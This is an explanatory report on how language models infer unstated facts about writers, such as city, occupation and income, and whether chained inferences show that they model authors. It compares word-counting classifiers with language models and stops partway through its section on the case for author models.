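# Inferring a writer's location, occupation and income by chained reasoning: what it shows about how language models represent authors

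## The inference and the question it raises

Attribute inference means working out a fact about a writer that they did not state in their text, such as their city, job or income range. Human readers do it constantly, and language models can do it too. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to answer requests.

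A much-repeated example comes from Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, an early broad study of how well off-the-shelf language models infer personal facts. Somebody grumbles online about an intersection on the way to work: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, named Melbourne as the writer's home and explained that drivers make hook turns particularly in that city. (The comment is synthetic. Staab and colleagues printed stand-ins that stay close to real Reddit posts, so as not to expose anyone.)

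A hook turn is a way of turning right in a country that drives on the left. The driver pulls over to the far left of the intersection, waits for the lights to change, and then crosses all the lanes. Few places allow cars to do this. Most of Australia gave it up decades ago, but Melbourne kept it at some central intersections because it keeps the middle of the road clear for trams.

The inference depends entirely on one rare phrase, "hook turn". Without it, the comment describes a person who commutes and dislikes an intersection, which fits an enormous number of people. An inference that goes in one step from a distinctive word or phrase to an attribute is a lookup. A lookup can still be wrong. Cyclists in Denmark have to turn this way too, and for many years so did scooter riders at most intersections in Taiwan. Melbourne is still very likely, partly because "hook turn" is the Australian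 name for the maneuver.

The comment contains nothing about Melbourne's traffic rules, so GPT-4 had to get that information from its training. Such facts about places, prices, institutions and customs outside the text are called world knowledge, and even a lookup requires some.

### An inference that needs a chain

Compare an invented comment:

> Ferry past the stadium again tonight, then twelve hours on nights at the hospital. I used to drive but they doubled the bridge toll.

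Many port cities have a commuter ferry. Fewer have one that passes a stadium, and fewer still also have a bridge for the same trip with a toll that recently doubled. A reader who knows enough about ferries, stadiums and tolls may be able to identify the city from these clues together, though each clue alone would fit dozens.

The hospital and the night shifts suggest that the writer is most likely a nurse, but porters, cleaners, security guards and junior doctors also work nights, and their pay differs a good deal. The pay band comes last and depends on both the location and the job, since a nurse in an expensive coastal city earns more than a nurse in a small inland town. The writer has not mentioned a city, a job title or a salary.

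This is a chained inference, which reaches an attribute only through an intermediate conclusion or through several clues taken together. The ferry comment involves both. A reader pools the clues of the ferry, the stadium and the toll, and has to reach intermediate conclusions about the city and the job before the question about pay makes much sense. The distinction matters because pooling clues may take much less machinery than reasoning through a conclusion. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026), which is about removing private clues from text, describes language models that "aggregate weak signals distributed across a text". That phrase describes pooling well, but it also fits a program that merely adds up points for each word.

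A chain of uncertain inferences is less likely to be entirely correct than any one of its steps. Suppose, hypothetically, that a reader has an 80% chance of being right about the city and, independently, a 60% chance of being right about the job, and that when both are right, the reader picks the right pay band 80% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 38%. The reader will name the right pay band more often than that, because pay bands are wide and a wrong guess about the job can still lead to the right band. A correct final answer therefore does not prove that the earlier steps were correct, or that there were any.

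One of the synthetic comments in Staab and colleagues' paper allows a short chain of the same type. The writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing and calls it their only memory from first grade. First-graders are about six, so the writer was born around 1963 and was about 60 when the paper came out. Working this out requires knowing how old first-graders are and doing a subtraction. But a reader who simply associates live memories of the moon landing with people of around sixty gets nearly the same answer, and Staab and colleagues accepted any age within five years.

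The last step in the ferry inference, from job and city to income, has a similar weakness. In a side experiment, Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 census records of foreign-born New Yorkers, with fields such as area, occupation and marital status, and asked it to predict income. GPT-4 did almost as well as a conventional classifier trained on roughly 100,000 such records. These records are rows of codes and have no author in the relevant sense. A model can therefore infer income from job and city using general knowledge of what jobs pay in different places, without representing the particular person writing on the ferry.

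### Programs that count words

Attribute inference is older than language models. *SPARC* (2026), which introduces a collection of transcribed speech for studying the problem, traces it to classifiers for age and gender, including those that research teams entered in a series of competitions called PAN. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes classification as assigning a category to an input. Here the input is a person's writing and the category is "woman", "under 25" or "Melbourne".

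The simplest kind that works reasonably well is the word-counting, or bag-of-words, classifier. It predicts a label from how often each word or short phrase occurs, and it ignores order and meaning. If it counts single words, "the nurse drove the doctor home" and "the doctor drove the nurse home" are the same input. It learns how strongly each word or phrase goes with each label from many correctly labelled texts. If enough Melburnians in the training set complained about hook turns, the phrase would count heavily towards Melbourne, and the program would give GPT-4's answer without any information about trams or traffic lights.

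Programs only slightly more complex than this can outperform people. In *Discriminating Gender on Twitter*, Burger, Henderson and colleagues trained a classifier on the tweets of about 147,000 users whose gender they knew from linked blog profiles. The program recorded only which words, word pairs and short strings of characters each user had ever tweeted. The pairs and strings preserve some word order, which a pure bag of words does not. From tweets alone, the program identified gender correctly for 75.5% of users, compared with 54.9% for always guessing "female".

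Burger and colleagues then showed the same tweets to paid online workers. The average worker scored 68.7%, and of the 130 or so who judged at least a hundred users, only about 5% did better than the program. The signals were as simple as "love", "haha", "cute" and exclamation marks for women, and fragments of "Google" for men.

The human baseline was weak. Anonymous workers paid per judgment have little reason to try hard, and those who made the most judgments did worse than average. Still, *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews* (2020) also reports, from a smaller test, that a text classifier outperformed the majority vote of three volunteers on 300 reviews.

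Gender is also easier to infer than city or pay, because there are only two options and many small stylistic habits correlate with it. A program that infers gender well may therefore do badly on the others. Still, simple methods can infer more than gender. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, used a small neural network to turn Reddit comments into lists of numbers, then trained two simple classifiers, logistic regression and decision trees, on those numbers. The network captures some of a sentence's meaning, so the system is somewhat more sophisticated than word counting.

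The method detected whether a writer was a woman, whether they were from the United States and whether they were under 25. On each trait, it beat always guessing the most common answer by about 0.25 on the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Agarwalla and Sayer had first searched for promising pairings of forum and trait, so the averages probably overstate how well the method works. They take their result as a sign that larger language models may be better at the same inferences, which is plausible. The result also means that very simple programs can infer much of this information.

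### What an author model would be

An author model is an internal representation of the writer that persists through a text and shapes many different predictions about it. If a language model inferred from the ferry comment that the writer was a night nurse in an expensive port city, and retained that conclusion, the conclusion should affect more than its answer to a question about pay. It should also affect which words the model predicts in the writer's next post, what bedtime it predicts for them, and how much it explains when they ask about a drug dose. A program that can produce the word "nurse" on request, but is otherwise unaffected, does not have an author model in this sense.

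In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) claims that language models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. Andreas also claims that these representations causally affect what the model predicts.

Andreas illustrates the idea with a toy encyclopedia. One kind of author believes one set of statements, a second kind believes a different set, and a third kind believes everything in both. Each article has a single author and isn't labeled with the author's kind. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles. A simple readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token (the unit of text it predicts) recovered the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for articles by the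 first kind, it produced statements typical of that kind 89% of the time. The network had learned to infer the kind of author because that helped it predict the rest of the article, and this inference influenced the text it produced.

This is about as clear as such evidence gets, but it comes from an artificial setting in which an author is only a list of beliefs. Andreas's claim is also about beliefs and goals. Whether anything similar holds for a real writer's city, job or income is a separate question.

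Others have inferred more directly from correct guesses that language models represent authors. In *Language Models Model Us*, a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-3.5 was given about 300 words of essays from each of a set of dating profiles and identified the writer's gender correctly 86% of the time, against a baseline of about 50%. Its probability estimates for age and sexual orientation were no better than the baseline. The post suggests that a model which can confidently name a user's gender probably represents it internally at some level. One commenter goes further, saying that they were most convinced of "deep modeling of the data generator" by a related ability, guessing which famous authors an unknown writer resembles.

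But Burger and colleagues' classifier also has an internal representation of gender, if a running score counts as one. Nobody would call that score a model of the author, because the classifier uses it only to predict gender and then discards it.

Most research on attribute inference is about privacy, so it mostly measures how often models are right and reveals little about how they reach their answers. A person whose city leaks is equally exposed whether the model reasoned its way there or matched a phrase. The question of accuracy is fairly settled. Even *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which is about six frontier models misjudging an author's age, calls it well established that language models infer author attributes at scale.

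### The question

Simple classifiers predict many attributes of writers, sometimes better than people do, without anything that deserves to be called an author model. Correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that a language model has one. Some people point instead to chained inferences like the one about the ferry. They argue that no table of words and weights could get from a toll and a night shift to a salary, so a system that does so must be forming a picture of the person. But adding up clues, or directly associating certain words with certain incomes, might produce the same answers without any chain. A system might also reason from clue to clue without keeping a lasting representation of the writer that affects its other predictions. These possibilities raise the question of whether chained inferences are the right evidence for author models.

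The report begins with a formal analysis of what word counting can compute and what modelling a writer would require. It then covers comparisons of trained classifiers with language models, and tests graded by difficulty. It ends with experiments that remove or control the clues, experiments on multi-step reasoning in general, and studies of whether models use a writer's attributes without being asked to.

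## What a word-counting classifier can and cannot compute

A word-counting classifier turns the word counts of a text into a score for each label. O'Connor (2024), in *Logistic Regression for Text Classification*, sets out the usual version, in which the program has one weight for every pairing of a label and a word and picks the label with the highest score. With a bias for each label, the score is

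> score(label) = bias(label) + the sum, over all words, of weight(label, word) × count(word)

The bias is the label's score before the program has counted any words, and it is usually higher for common labels. The score is additive, so a word contributes the same amount whatever other words appear with it.

Suppose a program has to choose between three American cities. Rahimi, Cohn and Baldwin (2017), in *A Neural Model for User Geolocation and Lexical Dialectology*, list words that their location classifier tied to particular cities. New York's include "mets", after the baseball team. Philadelphia's include "septa", the transit agency, and "jawn", a local word for more or less anything. The weights here are invented:

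| | New York | Chicago | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| bias | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| "mets" | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| "train" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "septa" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| "jawn" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

If every word outside the table has a weight of zero, the comment "Missed the Mets game because the SEPTA train was late" scores 1.0 + 2.0 + 0.4 + 0.0 = 3.4 for New York, 0.0 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 3.0 = 3.6 for Philadelphia, and 0.1 for Chicago. The standard way to turn scores into probabilities is to raise e to the power of each score and divide each result by their sum. That gives Philadelphia 54% and New York 44%. If the writer adds "the whole jawn was a waste of money", Philadelphia's score rises to 6.1 and its probability to 93%.

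The simplest way for a program to learn its weights is naive Bayes, which Jurafsky and Martin describe. For each label, it calculates what share of the training text each word makes up, and uses the logarithm of that share as the word's weight. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, which is the correct way to combine clues that are independent of each other given the label. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, mention as one reason to study weighted sums that the best decision from independent pieces of evidence takes that form.

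Suppose that the ferry, the stadium and the toll in the comment each raise the odds of one port city over a rival fivefold. If the clues are independent, together they raise the odds 125-fold, and an additive score gives exactly that figure. Word counting is therefore good at combining weak clues. Chained inferences can be evidence of something more than word counting only in cases where adding fails.

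### The order of words

"I grew up in Leeds and moved to Perth" describes somebody who lives in Perth. If we swap the two cities, the writer lives in Leeds. Both versions contain the same nine words, once each, so their word counts are identical. Any classifier that computes its answer from the counts alone must therefore name the same city for both writers, and it will be wrong about at least one of them.

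The proof applies to any classifier whose only input is word counts, including a decision tree or a large neural network, because it doesn't depend on the score being additive. *Actuarial Applications of Natural Language Processing Using Transformers* (2022) makes the same point about insurance claims. Two accident reports can have identical word counts but differ over which driver was at fault. Counts may still work well for telling car accidents from fires.

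How much accuracy a word-counting classifier loses by ignoring word order depends on the texts. If four in five people who write about moving between Leeds and Perth moved to Perth, a program that always answers "Perth" would be right 80% of the time without using word order. Its accuracy would be limited to 50% only if the test paired every sentence with a version that swaps the two cities.

The obvious repair is to count adjacent word pairs as well as single words. "To Perth" and "to Leeds" then get separate weights, and the two sentences come apart. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, tried this with fastText, a classifier only slightly more complex than the additive score. Their task was to predict the tags on photos from titles and captions, with about 312,000 possible tags. Adding pairs raised the share of correct first guesses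 from 41.1% to 46.1%. (The version with pairs still tagged a photo captioned "euclid avenue" as New York. It was Cleveland.)

Pairs capture order only over a short distance, though. Consider this invented sentence:

> I moved to Leeds, then moved to Perth, then moved into teaching.

This time, swapping the cities leaves the counts of words, word pairs and three-word runs unchanged, because each city sits between "moved to" and "then moved". The shortest runs that differ are four words long, such as "I moved to Leeds". Counting longer runs would distinguish the two versions, but a longer sentence could cause the same problem again.

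Longer runs of words are much rarer than shorter ones. *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) notes that a program counting runs of words treats each run as a separate item, even when two runs share most of their words. What it learns about "I moved to Leeds" doesn't help it with "we moved to Leeds". Counting runs therefore makes possible what counting single words cannot do, but it requires more labelled text, and the amount required grows quickly with the length of the run.

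### Words that depend on each other

Suppose four comments differ only in the season and month they mention, such as "It's July and winter is dragging on". Winter with July, or summer with January, means that the writer is in the southern hemisphere, and the other two combinations mean that the writer is in the northern.

With only two labels, all that matters is the difference between their scores. Each word can therefore have a single weight, positive if it favours the south and negative if it favours the north. Let b stand for the bias plus the weights of all the words that the four comments share. To get every comment right, the program needs weights that satisfy four inequalities:

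- b + winter + July > 0 (south)
- b + summer + January > 0 (south)
- b + winter + January < 0 (north)
- b + summer + July < 0 (north)

Adding the two southern lines gives 2b + winter + summer + July + January > 0. Adding the two northern lines gives 2b + winter + summer + July + January < 0. The left-hand sides are identical, and no number is both above and below zero. So no set of weights satisfies all four inequalities, however much labelled text the program learns from.

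The four comments can be drawn as the corners of a square, with the seasons along the bottom and the months up the side. The two southern comments are at opposite corners, and the two northern comments are at the other two. A weighted sum with a cut-off corresponds to a straight line across the square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The labels are therefore not linearly separable, meaning that no weighted sum and cut-off divides them correctly.

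Minsky and Papert proved the same thing for a rule, written in symbols, that amounts to "both or neither". This is another form of the hemisphere rule, which places the writer in the south if the comment has both "winter" and "July", or neither. They also measured how far a rule is from being additive by its order, the smallest number k such that a weighted sum can express the rule using features that each depend on at most k items. A rule that a weighted sum of single words can express has order 1, and "both or neither" has order 2. The rule "an odd number of these items is present" has an order equal to the number of items, so at least one feature has to depend on all of them.

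Minsky and Papert (1969) developed this into a book, *Perceptrons*, about machines that decide by adding up evidence. The name comes from a pattern-recognition machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced about a decade earlier. A word-counting classifier is a perceptron whose features are the words in a text.

As with word order, the failure may be hard to see in an accuracy figure. For any three of the four comments, some set of weights gets all three right. Nearly nine in ten people live in the northern hemisphere, so a program that always answers "north" would do well on a random sample of writers. Real comments also contain other words, including place names, that are evidence for one hemisphere whatever the time of year.

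There are two good replies to the contradiction itself. One is to give the program a feature that records whether "winter" and "July" both occur anywhere in the text. A bias of 0.5, weights of −1 on "winter" and on "July", and a weight of 2 on the new feature then solve the problem. Comments with both words or neither score 0.5, and comments with only one of them score −0.5. Jurafsky and Martin call such features interactions. In their example, a full stop after "St." probably doesn't end the sentence if the word before "St." has a capital letter.

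But a person has to think of that conjunction, and a person who adds "winter and July" to a program for locating writers already knows that July is winter in the southern hemisphere. A program could instead generate every conjunction automatically, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion possible pairs and 21 trillion triples. Most of these will never appear in the labelled texts, and most of the rest will appear too rarely to yield a reliable weight.

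The other reply is to use a nonlinear classifier, such as a neural network with a hidden layer of units between the word counts and the final score. One unit can switch on when "winter" and "July" are both present, and another when "summer" and "January" are. The final score can then depend only on whether either unit is on. The textbook chapter *Breaking Through* describes this as mapping the input into a new space where the labels are linearly separable. The network learns that mapping from examples, so nobody needs to specify the conjunction by hand.

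Theorists have studied how many examples this takes, mostly for "exactly one of two", the opposite of "both or neither". *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves that an ordinary network with one hidden layer can find the two relevant features among d candidates from roughly d examples. Kernel methods, which fix their combinations of features in advance, need on the order of d². With 10,000 candidate words, and ignoring constants, the network needs ten thousand examples and a kernel method needs a hundred million. Larger combinations can require far more examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) cites a result for networks of fixed width in which, when k features interact, the number of examples grows as d to the power k + 1.

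Those results concern idealized data in which every feature is common, but most words are rare. If "winter" and "July" each appear in one labelled text in a thousand, and the two are independent, only one text in a million contains both.

Rahimi and colleagues' location classifier was a network with one hidden layer over word counts. On three collections of tweets, its best version located more users to within 161 kilometres than a linear classifier did, by two to five percentage points. The gain may be modest because most clues to location simply add up, or because useful combinations were too rare in the tweets for the network to learn them.

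### Rent and take-home pay

If somebody writes that their rent is 2,400 a month, or 30% of their take-home pay, then they take home 2,400 ÷ 0.30 = 8,000 a month, or 96,000 a year. Their salary before tax is higher. Neither number is enough alone. The same rent at 60% of take-home pay would mean 48,000 a year.

A table of weights can do this calculation, even though it involves division, because logarithms turn division into subtraction. If "2,400" has a weight of 7.78, its natural logarithm, and "30%" has a weight of 1.20, which is minus the logarithm of 0.30, the sum is 8.99, the logarithm of 8,000. Adding a bias of −8.80 then makes the score positive exactly when the writer takes home more than 80,000 a year, or about 6,667 a month. With several pay bands, the program can give higher bands proportionally steeper weights and suitable biases, so that the winning band rises with the sum.

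The weights are hard to learn. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024) points out that word counts make every word equally different from every other, so "cake" is no closer to "cookie" than to "court". The same is true of numbers. The program can learn a weight for "2,400" only from labelled texts that contain it, and it learns nothing from them about "2,450", or even about "2400" without the comma.

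Additivity does help here. If rents run from 500 to 5,000 in steps of ten, and shares run from 10% to 60% in whole percentages, there are 451 rents and 51 shares, which make 23,001 combinations. The program needs only 502 weights to cover them all, and it can correctly handle a rent and a share that never appeared together in training. It still needs several labelled examples of each number, from writers whose pay is on record.

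A designer could get around most of this by supplying numerical features, such as the logarithm of a review's length in Jurafsky and Martin's worked example. With the logarithms of the rent and the share as features, the program has only two weights and a bias to learn, and it can handle rents that weren't in its training data. But something else has to find the rent in the text, which is harder than the division. "My rent is 2,000 and my car payment is 500" has the same word counts as the sentence with the two amounts swapped, so the problem of word order comes back.

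### Words missing from the labelled texts

A word-counting classifier can't use a word absent from its training texts. The standard treatment for naive Bayes, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, is to delete such words from the text before scoring it. If no labelled text mentions a hook turn, the phrase that revealed the writer's location as Melbourne adds nothing to the score. The classifier could use the phrase if it had a suitable weight for it, but it can't learn that weight without examples.

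Working systems often discard more than this. Rahimi and colleagues dropped every word that fewer than ten users had tweeted. Mahmud, Nichols and Drews (2014), in *Home Location Identification of Twitter Users*, kept a term only if at least 5% of the people in some location had used it and its use was concentrated enough in one place. "Vegas" passed because 86% of its distribution fell in the Pacific time zone, while "grass" failed because no city had more than 31%. Filters like these remove a lot of noise, but they also remove rare words that may be the best clue in the text, such as the name of a small ferry terminal that only a few commuters mention.

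Rare words are a large part of any vocabulary. The University of Illinois' *CS440 Lectures* give 30% as an example of the share of distinct words that occur only once in a dataset, and list proper names and numbers among the typical rare words. Clues such as landmarks and rents are therefore often rare words. More labelled text adds some of the missing words, but each new batch also contains new rare ones. Coverage is also uneven. Rahimi and colleagues' errors within the United States were highest in states with few training users, such as Maine and Montana.

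Word embeddings are a better way to handle words missing from the labelled texts than adding more labels. An embedding is a list of numbers for a word, computed from the other words that often occur near it in a large amount of unlabelled text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. If "jawn" never occurs in the labelled texts but often occurs near "septa" and "philly" in the unlabelled ones, its embedding will probably resemble theirs, and the classifier can give it a similar weight.

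*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows how much geography such lists contain. Barenholtz averaged the word embeddings in each of 39,585 place names and fitted a linear formula to predict latitude and longitude from the averages. On places not used in the fitting, the formula explained 50% to 59% of the variation in coordinates, compared with 88% to 91% for the internal states of Llama-2, a language model. Most of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country, and neither method was good at ordering places within a country.

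So an additive classifier can use world knowledge that nobody labelled for it. Needing outside facts does not by itself put an inference beyond such a classifier.

Embeddings don't make the classifier less additive, though. Joulin and colleagues' program averages the embeddings of the words in a text and passes the average to a linear classifier. Each word therefore has a fixed weight for each label, equal to the dot product of the word's embedding and the label's own list of numbers. This is the original formula divided by the length of the text, except that words with similar embeddings must have similar weights. Swapping the cities in "I grew up in Leeds and moved to Perth" doesn't change the average, and the four hemisphere inequalities still contradict each other.

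### Representation and data

A classifier cannot represent a rule when no setting of its weights produces that rule. It can represent the rule but may be unable to learn it when a suitable setting exists and the labelled texts are too few to find it. For an additive score over single words, Leeds and Perth and the hemispheres are limits of representation. The rent and the unseen words are limits of data. The replies affect them differently:

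| Change to the classifier | Leeds and Perth | Hemispheres | Rent and share of pay | Unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent word pairs | Lifted where two neighbouring words show the order | Remains, unless season and month are adjacent | Remains | Remains, and unseen pairs are commoner still |
| Hand-built conjunctions | Remains | Lifted | Remains | Remains |
| Averaged word embeddings | Remains | Remains | Eased, if similar numbers have similar embeddings | Eased for words in the unlabelled text |
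| Hidden layer over word counts | Remains | Lifted, given enough examples | Remains | Remains |
| Far more labelled text | Remains | Remains | Eased | Eased |

Designers can combine these changes. The convolutional network in *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks* learns embeddings for short stretches of text, so a unit that responds to "I love" will probably also respond to "we love", even if "we love" never occurred in training. This eases both the word-order problem and the shortage of data, but it goes well beyond counting words.

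Adding features can enlarge the set of rules that a machine can represent, which *Perceptrons* calls its "repertoire". Minsky and Papert proved that with a feature for every combination of items, a weighted sum can represent every rule about which items are present. The hemispheres need only one extra feature. A full set for twenty words has about a million features, and a full set for three hundred words has more features than there are atoms in the observable universe.

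Even with a large enough repertoire of features, the machine has to find the right weights in a reasonable time. Minsky and Papert complained that enthusiasts for perceptrons cited proofs that learning would eventually succeed without asking how long it would take. In their view, "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". For a word-counting classifier, that structure might be a well-chosen conjunction or a good set of embeddings. In the extreme case, one of the features is already the answer, as when a human reader supplies the writer's city, and the classifier needs only one weight per label.

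A claim that word counting cannot infer a writer's income must specify the features and the training set. A table of words and weights could get from mentions of a toll and a night shift to a salary. Suppose nurses earn 20% more than the average worker everywhere, and every job pays 30% more in a certain port city than it does nationally. Nurses in that city then earn 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 times the national average, and adding the logarithms of the two factors gives the logarithm of their combined effect. Real pay doesn't follow this pattern exactly, but pay bands are wide, so a sum of weights on "hospital", "nights", "ferry" and "toll" could often land in the right one.

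A better test would use specially chosen texts. It could pair each text with a version in which the cities are swapped, or present each text in all four combinations of season and month. A classifier that adds up scores for single words would get at most half of the first set right and at most three-quarters of the second, however it was trained. A perfect result on either set would therefore rule out that classifier, though one that uses word pairs or a hidden layer might still pass.

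## When inferring a fact about a writer amounts to modelling the writer

A language model with perfect scores on those two sets of texts must be doing more than adding up scores for single words. People who treat chained inferences as evidence of author models draw a bigger conclusion, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Word-counting classifiers predict facts about writers without having an author model.
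2. Inferring some facts about writers requires a chain.
3. Word-counting classifiers cannot carry out such chains.
4. Language models can.
5. Therefore, language models have an author model.

The four premises could all be true and the conclusion still false. A similar argument would be that rowing boats cross water without wings, some crossings are too long for a rowing boat, and steamships make those crossings, so steamships have wings. Those premises show that a steamship has something a rowing boat lacks, but not what it is.

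Whether word counters fail at chained inference depends on their features and training data, and experiments are needed to show whether language models perform it. Even if both claims hold, the argument also needs the premise that anything able to carry out a chained inference about a writer has a model of that writer.

### Reasoning about places and pay

That further premise is false. Imagine a program with two tables. The first lists port cities and records whether each has a commuter ferry that passes a stadium and whether a bridge toll there has recently doubled. The second lists what hospitals in each city pay for night work. When somebody types in the clues from the ferry comment, the program uses the first table to find the one city that matches, then looks up that city's pay in the second.

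The program makes a chained inference with an intermediate conclusion, but it contains no representation of any person, because it stores only information about ferries, bridges and wages.

The inference is impressive mostly because of the knowledge of the world it requires. A defender of the argument can object that a person did the hard part by picking out the clues in the comment. This is partly right, since somebody had to work out that the ferry trip was the writer's own and that "nights" meant a shift. But that is ordinary reading comprehension and a small part of the chain.

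The same skill can also be used to infer facts about a character in a story. If a novel begins with Marta taking the ferry past the stadium to a twelve-hour night shift at the hospital, a well-informed reader can work out her city and estimate her pay by the same steps. These inferences don't show that the reader has a model of the novelist.

A correct answer could come from any of three abilities. The first is predicting a label, where the system associates features of a text with "Melbourne" or "nurse" without representing whom the label describes. The second is deducing a fact about the speaker, meaning whoever says "I" in the text. This takes some understanding of who did what, but the speaker may be invented, and the system may discard the conclusion as soon as it has answered. The third is holding an author model, which outlasts the answer and represents the person who produced the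 text, even when somebody else says "I". In an ordinary Reddit comment the speaker and the author are the same person, so accuracy on such comments can't show which of the last two abilities a system used.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a user model more loosely, as the set of inferences that a language model makes about the user. By that definition a single correct guess is a small user model, and the argument's conclusion follows almost trivially. The paper's experiment shows why the stricter definition is useful. A user mentions liking the gym and heavy weights, and the start of the assistant's reply is written in advance as a Wikipedia-style information box with a gender field that the model has to fill in. This shows what the model infers when it has to give an answer, but not whether it would have inferred anything about gender otherwise.

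### Tests that separate the three

The ferry comment can help tell these abilities apart if we change the speaker and keep the clues the same. The table gives the answers each kind of system should produce when asked about the author's job and city.

| Version of the comment | Predicts labels | Deduces facts about the speaker | Has an author model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | Hospital worker, port city | The speaker is a hospital worker in the port city | The author is probably the same person |
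| Third person: "She took the ferry past the stadium again" | Hospital worker, port city | "She" works at the hospital, and there is no "I" to locate | The author may know her, and may live nearby |
| Quotation: "My sister texted me", then the comment | Hospital worker, port city | The sister works at the hospital | The author has a sister there, and may live anywhere |
| As the opening of a short story | Hospital worker, port city | The narrator works at the hospital | The author writes fiction, with job and city uncertain |

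Rewriting the comment in the third person changes only a few pronouns and verbs, which carry little information about places or jobs, so a word-counting classifier will hardly change its answer. A system that models the author should become less certain, but the port city is still a decent guess because people mostly write about those around them. However, a system could also pass this test with a crude rule, such as ignoring every clue unless "I" occurs nearby.

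The quotation is harder to handle with a crude rule because it still contains "I used to drive". The system has to work out whom each "I" refers to. A system that gets this right is doing more than predicting labels, though it might still have no lasting representation of the person who wrote "my sister texted me".

Some evidence suggests that language models treat a person described as "she" much as they treat a writer who says "I". Andreas's claim that language models infer beliefs and goals covers the agents mentioned in a text as well as its author. In one short story that GPT-3 completed, Syd eats a colleague's lunch from the office freezer and then refills the lunchbox from a vending machine so that the colleague won't notice. To continue a story like this sensibly, a model has to keep track of what two people know, neither of whom is the author.

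More recent evidence comes from *Story Imprinting* (2026), in which researchers trained models further on third-person stories about human characters. The characters' traits and behaviours then appeared in the Assistant, the persona that a chat model adopts when it talks to users. This suggests that the model's representations of the characters and the Assistant overlap. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a general explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during initial training, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the Assistant. If that is right, a model may locate a real commuter with the same mechanisms that it uses to locate Marta. It could still have models of authors, but it wouldn't need mechanisms specific to authors to locate commuters.

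Fiction and lies are the best way to separate the speaker from the author. In an invented advertisement that reads "As a nurse of twenty years, I never start a shift without these drops," the speaker is a nurse, but the author is probably somebody in marketing. A reader infers this from the text's purpose, since no single word shows it.

In 1961, the literary critic Wayne Booth used the term "implied author" for the author as a work presents them, who may differ from the person who wrote it. A language model that has only the text can at best model the implied author, unless it recognises the real one.

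In *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025) tested how well six language models detect unreliable narrators. Annotators with degrees in English literature labelled 817 first-person passages from fiction, blogs, Reddit and hotel reviews. Following Booth, the study excluded narrators who lie on purpose. The task proved very hard for the models, but this doesn't show that they fail to represent authors, because a model with a good idea of the author might still apply the labelling scheme badly. A good score could also mislead, since one of the three categories applies whenever a narrator uses a phrase such as "it's hard to remember", and a program that searched for stock phrases might do fairly well on that category without representing an author.

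### Changing one clue

Another test leaves the speaker alone and changes a single clue, to see whether the model's other answers change to match. Suppose the writer is a nurse, and only two cities are possible. In the expensive port, 80% of nurses are in the higher of two pay bands. In a cheaper rival, 30% are. If the clues make the port 90% likely, the chance of the higher pay band should be

> 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

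Now replace the doubled toll with a detail that fits the cheaper city better, so that the port is only 20% likely. The chance of the higher band should fall to

> 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40

If one word-counting classifier predicts city and a separate one predicts pay, nothing keeps their answers consistent in this way. The new detail might change the predicted city completely but leave the pay band unchanged, because the pay classifier learned no weight for those words. If a language model's answers change together by about the right amount, its estimate of pay probably depends on its estimate of the city, or on something closely related.

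Changing the job as well makes the test stricter. In a country with a national pay scale for nurses, moving to the cheaper city should barely affect a nurse's pay but could affect a bartender's a lot. An additive score over single words cannot represent this, because the effect of the city depends on the job.

The test has two weaknesses. It assumes that the changed clue affects the model's estimate of pay only through the city, but a complaint about a toll might also suggest that the writer is short of money. More importantly, consistent answers don't show that the model retains anything about the writer between questions. It could work out the city afresh for each question and keep nothing, which would be good reasoning about the writer without an author model.

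To test whether the conclusion persists, an experimenter has to look at responses in which the model wasn't asked to describe the author. Suppose the ferry commuter asks when to take a tablet labelled to be taken once a day, in the morning. A model that has retained its conclusion about night shifts might ask when they wake up. But the word "nights" could explain this more simply, because it is in the conversation and often occurs near advice about sleep and medicine. Better evidence would be an effect of something the text never states, such as a price in the right currency when the commuter hasn't named a country. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that signs of identity in users' writing change the answers models give about medicine, law and salaries.

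### The case for author models

The best theoretical argument for author models is that a system trained to predict text does better if it infers who is writing, because an economist, a schoolchild and a Ukrainian engineer continue the same sentence differently. The model can therefore learn to identify authors without being trained specifically to do so. This argument doesn't involve chained reasoning. *Truesight*, a LessWrong post, takes its title from a forum term for a language model's ability to infer facts about an author that the text doesn't state. The post proposes a way to measure that ability.

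The mathematics behind this is simple. For any text, the probability of the next word is

> P(next word | text) = the sum, over all possible authors, of P(author | text) × P(next word | text, author)

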